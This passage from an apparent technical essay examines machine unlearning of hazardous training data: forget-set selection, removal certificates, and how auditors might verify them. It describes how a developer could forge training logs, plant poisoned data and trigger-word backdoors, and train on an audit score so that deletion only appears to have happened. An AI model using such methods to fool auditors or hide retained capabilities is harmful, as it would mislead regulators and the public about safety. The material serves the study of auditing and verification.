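The definition addresses what to put in the forget set, a question that certificates of removal leave open. Pandey and Kulkarni start from the idea that a small part of a subject's documents often has most of its statistical influence. They compare removing unwanted documents at random with removing selected ones. For bell curves that are far apart, selection comes closer to the theoretical optimum, though neither method reaches it. A smaller forget set would help with certificates whose noise grows with the number of deletions, such as those for Pandey and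 colleagues' regressions, but not with noisy fine-tuning.

For hazardous data, a smaller forget set is also a risk, because the reference model learns from every unwanted document that stays in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed about 35 million documents from the main phase of training. If 1 per cent of them had stayed, that would be about 350,000 documents, some 14 times the number of hazardous papers used in their fine-tuning attacks. Many of the 350,000 would be harmless, but they could still include many hazardous ones.

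The guarantee for the retained documents is also weaker than a certificate with the same number, because b describes a single document. If the documents are independent, the composition rule allows the difference to grow with the square root of their number. In the example with scores, the b of 0.2 becomes about 4,000 for a corpus of 410 million documents, the size of O'Brien and colleagues' main training set. To get 0.27 for the whole corpus, b would have to be about 0.000013. Models trained on two collections can therefore be very different even if the collections are nearly identical when compared one document at a time.

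The condition on unwanted documents has a different weakness. Pandey and Kulkarni show that it implies some measurement has clearly different averages on the edited data and the unwanted documents. With a = 2.8, the averages of some measurement between 0 and 1 differ by at least 0.84. But that measurement could be the share of technical vocabulary, and the edited data could still contain the same dangerous facts in plainer words. To connect the condition with safety, someone would have to show that the measurement tracks the hazardous ability.

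The method also needs samples already sorted into unwanted documents and documents to keep, so it depends on the same filters as before. It assumes that these samples are independent draws from fixed distributions. Pandey and Kulkarni work out what is achievable for Gaussian distributions, some other one-dimensional distributions and a standard model of noisy signals, all of which are far simpler than a collection of scientific papers.

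## Checking a certificate from outside

A certificate of removal describes a random procedure, so nobody can confirm it by examining the one set of weights a developer releases. In the example with the records 1, 2 and 9, an approximate update moves the parameter to 1.6, and adding noise with σ = 0.2 might then give 1.73. The certificate of μ = 0.5 depends on all the other values the noise could have produced. A developer who typed in 1.73 would release the same model with no guarantee. Released weights can still be evidence against a certificate. A value of 4, for example, would look suspicious because it is 12.5 standard deviations from the retrained value of 1.5.

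### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the same weights could have come from training with or without a given record. A gradient descent step depends only on the average gradient of its batch, so different batches can produce the same step. For example, a batch of 2 and 9 can move a parameter exactly as far as a batch of 5 and 6, because both average 5.5.

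A dishonest developer can forge a training log. The log is supposed to list the parameters after every step and the batch that produced them. A verifier recomputes each step and accepts the log if the results match within a small tolerance, needed because computers round differently. The developer can keep the parameters but replace every batch that contains an unwanted record with one that lacks it and has nearly the same gradient. The log then describes training without the record, although the model hasn't changed.

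Thudi and colleagues found a replacement by drawing random batches from the other records and keeping the closest match. With batches of 1,000 MNIST digits, the error was about 10⁻⁶. They also proved that forging becomes almost certain to succeed as batches grow, if the records are independent draws from one distribution, because the average gradients of large batches all approach the same mean.

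"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that forging invalidates every definition of approximate unlearning that refers only to the parameters. This goes too far for certificates, which compare how often two fixed procedures produce each model. Another route to the same weights may be much less likely. The forger also needs the true log to choose the replacements, so forging isn't a way of training without the record. But certificates still require someone to verify that the developer ran the certified algorithm, as the paper argues. A regulator therefore has to audit the process, including the code, the data and the run itself.

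Forged logs may be easier to detect than these results suggest. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much honest recomputations differ. For a similar network and the same batch size, the difference was about 10⁻⁸ on the same kind of processor and 10⁻⁷ on a different kind, so an error of 10⁻⁶ would stand out. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest error from honest recomputation at two of the three numerical precisions tested, and about 100 times at the third, bfloat16.

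The check was weakest when the forger replaced one record in a batch of 100 and training used bfloat16, a low-precision format common in large models. In that setting, forgery errors were sometimes no larger than honest ones. Forging was also easier for records that the model already predicted well, which suggests that a hazardous document with unique content would be harder to hide. The largest network in these tests had only 5.7 million parameters. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) analyzes the size of the set of usable replacements mathematically, but its analysis of batch training assumes a smooth loss.

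### What measured error rates can refute

An auditor who can rerun the procedure can try to tell its results from reference models. Under a certificate of μ, no test with false-alarm rate α can have a miss rate β below G_μ(α). Solving for μ gives

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

If a test has 5 per cent false alarms and 60 per cent misses, μ is at least 1.645 − 0.253 = 1.39, so a certificate of μ = 0.27 is false. A useless test, with 5 per cent false alarms and 95 per cent misses, gives a lower bound of zero however much the model has retained. An audit can therefore refute a certificate but cannot prove one, because a better test might exist.

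The auditor has only estimates of the two rates. The table shows what the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence if the measured rates are exactly 5 and 60 per cent.

| Runs of each kind | Proven lower bound on μ |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 1.18 |
| 10,000 | 1.32 |

Small violations take many runs to detect. Suppose a developer claims μ = 0.27 but the true value is 0.54. Even with the best possible test, the auditor needs about 550 runs in total for an 80 per cent chance of refuting the claim. If training is random, each run includes training a model from scratch, so the audit is too expensive for a developer who couldn't afford to retrain even once.

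The certificate for noisy fine-tuning covers any two starting models, so the auditor could repeat only the noisy steps, starting from the trained model in half of the runs and from random weights in the other half. This avoids retraining, but the auditor still has to run the noisy steps hundreds of times. This method also doesn't work for a certificate based on a measured distance, such as Dolgova and Stich's, which doesn't cover random weights.

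To audit model clipping on a small image classifier, Sarmasarkar and colleagues divided the candidate images into six batches, trained on a random three, unlearned those three and tried to guess which they had been. They used 100 test runs for each setting, plus 50 calibration runs for each of the 20 possible choices of three batches. With only ten runs, a simpler test gave a lower bound of zero even when it made no mistakes.

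Large failures take much less computation to find. Ten test runs and 50 calibration runs gave a lower bound of ε = 142.5 for a Newton-type method whose proof requires a convex loss, which the classifier doesn't have. Strictly, this refutes only guarantees with δ = 0, which Gaussian noise never provides, but rare events alone can hardly explain a value this large. The bound for the same method fell to 10 when the forget and retain sets came from mostly different classes, so an auditor who tests only one kind of forget set could miss most of a failure.

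A low bound is also hard to interpret. For a one-parameter model with a certified ε of 1, the best lower bound Sarmasarkar and colleagues obtained was 0.39, even with 200,000 test points.

### Signals planted in the training data

An auditor can avoid retraining by planting something in the training data whose effect on a reference model is known in advance. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, add random Gaussian noise ξ to some of the training images and keep a copy of it. After unlearning, they compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels of each original image, and then the score

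I = ⟨g, ξ⟩/(s‖g‖)

where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel. If the model never trained on the noisy image, g is independent of ξ, and I has a standard normal distribution. If a trace remains, the average score moves away from zero.

In one test, researchers planted noise in 750 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and trained a ResNet-18 on the full set. The scores followed a bell curve whose mean was 0.346 from zero before unlearning and 0.234 after noisy gradient descent on the retain set, so unlearning removed about a third of the signal. This method resembles noisy fine-tuning, but the noise it added had a standard deviation of only about 0.0003.

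Both values are the μ of a test on one image. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detection rate fell from 2.4 to 1.8 per cent. A low detection rate on one image is not enough, because a certificate has to cover the whole forget set, and the average over 750 images is 6.4 standard deviations from zero. As with a danger test, a procedure with a certificate of μ produces such a score with probability at most Φ(μ − 6.4), which is below 5 per cent for every μ up to 4.7. A single run can rule out all those values only because the failure is so large.

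Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods, each with up to 10 per cent of the original training computation, including further training on the retain set, gradient ascent on the forget set, retraining only the last layers and weakening the parameters that matter most for the forget set. They planted Gaussian noise, as well as data designed to lower overall accuracy, cause one particular mistake or make a trigger word change the output. The models were ResNet-18 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on film reviews. No method removed the effects of every kind of planted data, although most had passed a standard test that uses the loss to infer whether an example was in the training data.

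In one experiment, 750 altered images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 81.7 per cent. Further training on the retain set raised it to 87.7 per cent, compared with 89.2 per cent for retraining from scratch. Gradient ascent reduced it to 10 per cent, which is chance. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that planted data move the parameters in directions that clean data barely affect, so training on clean data can't move them back. Their evidence comes from a linear regression. Noise large enough for a certificate would not have this weakness, because it moves the parameters in every direction.

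The main limitation for hazardous data is that the auditor has to plant the signals before training, so documents that experts recognise as dangerous only afterwards won't contain any. With text, the noise goes into the numerical representations of the words, so the auditor also needs the developer's cooperation. The test would be more practical in a rehearsal on a smaller model, although success there wouldn't prove that the method works on the large one.

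### Evidence of deletion and its side effects

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) states that definitions comparing a model with a retrained one are generally not auditable, and proposes a statistical criterion for the model's outputs instead. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) also look for a measurement that doesn't require retraining, so that a developer can give evidence of deletion to the person who requested it. For each answer, they calculate how much the log-probability per token falls from the original model to the unlearned one. Their audit score is the probability that this fall is larger for a random forget example than for a random retained one.

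They assessed eleven unlearning methods on TOFU, the questions about invented authors, and MUSE, which uses news and books. A method had to produce a good audit score, forget the requested data, preserve the model's other knowledge, and keep outsiders from finding out which data the developer had removed. None met all four requirements. On TOFU, eight methods passed the audit and seven passed the forgetting test, but only four fully passed the leak test. Only DPO preserved the other knowledge well enough, and it failed the leak test.

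An unlearning method that greatly changes the model's answers about one person gives the developer a clear audit score, but the strange answers may also let anyone who queries the model infer that it once trained on that person's data. RMU passed the audit but failed the leak test. As in Chourasia and Shah's example, such a leak matters less for hazardous data than for personal data.

The audit score differs from a certificate because it compares the unlearned model with the original, not with a reference model. A model that has only learned to avoid the deleted answers can score very well, even if a little fine-tuning would bring them back. A properly retrained model could score badly if it can still infer the answers from other data.

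Tiwary and colleagues' solution shows how easily a developer can produce a good score. Its first stage trains the model directly on the audit measure until that measure falls far enough on the forget examples. The second stage hides the change from users by generating answers with the original model and rejecting those to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. This improved the average score on all four criteria, but it keeps the original model in use. Publishing the system's weights would therefore give attackers the model that unlearning was supposed to replace.

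### Auditing a noisy fine-tuning run

For noisy fine-tuning, an auditor has to check the run itself. Take the earlier settings C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, η = 0.01, T = 200 and σ = 21, without weight decay, which give μ = 0.27. The auditor would have to confirm four things:

1. The program clipped the starting parameters to C₀ and every gradient to C₁.
2. It drew fresh Gaussian noise with the stated σ for every parameter at every step. If σ was really 2.1, μ is 2.7.
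3. It took all the noisy steps. Stopping after 10 steps with the same σ raises μ to 0.63.
4. The retain set contains no hazardous data, either in the noisy steps or in the ordinary fine-tuning afterwards.

A run can use the same algorithm without guaranteeing any of this. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also ran model clipping with a radius of 5 and σ = 0.0001, which is far too little noise for the theorem. By the earlier formula, the last noisy step then guarantees only μ = 100,000.

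The noise is the hardest part to check. An auditor who has the parameters before and after a training step can recompute the clipped gradient update and subtract it from the change in parameters, which leaves the noise. With 20,000 parameters, the auditor can estimate σ to within about 1 per cent. This check doesn't show whether the developer tried many draws of the noise and kept the most accurate model.

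The noise also makes the log easier to forge. Replacing a batch changes a step by at most 2ηC₁ = 0.2, while the noise vector has a length of about 3,000. To check the batches, the auditor therefore needs the random seed, the number from which the program generates the noise. But anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the noise, so the certificate no longer holds against them. The auditor could choose the seed, which would also stop the developer from trying several, but the auditor and the developer would both have to keep it secret.

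Cryptography could reduce the need for this trust. In verifiable computation, a developer supplies a mathematical proof that a given program, run on given inputs, produced a given output. Some of these proofs keep the inputs hidden, so a developer could in principle prove that the noise came from an agreed seed without revealing the seed. Thudi and colleagues recommended verifiable computation in 2021 as a direction for research. They expected it to require too much computation for ordinary users and suggested that a trusted regulator could do the checking.

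Such a proof would cover the clipping, the noise and the number of steps, and show which records each step used. Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer could still run a correct computation on forged batches, so a regulator would also need rules about where the data came from. The proof would also not show whether one of the retained records is a reworded virology paper, or whether the developer has kept a copy of the original model.
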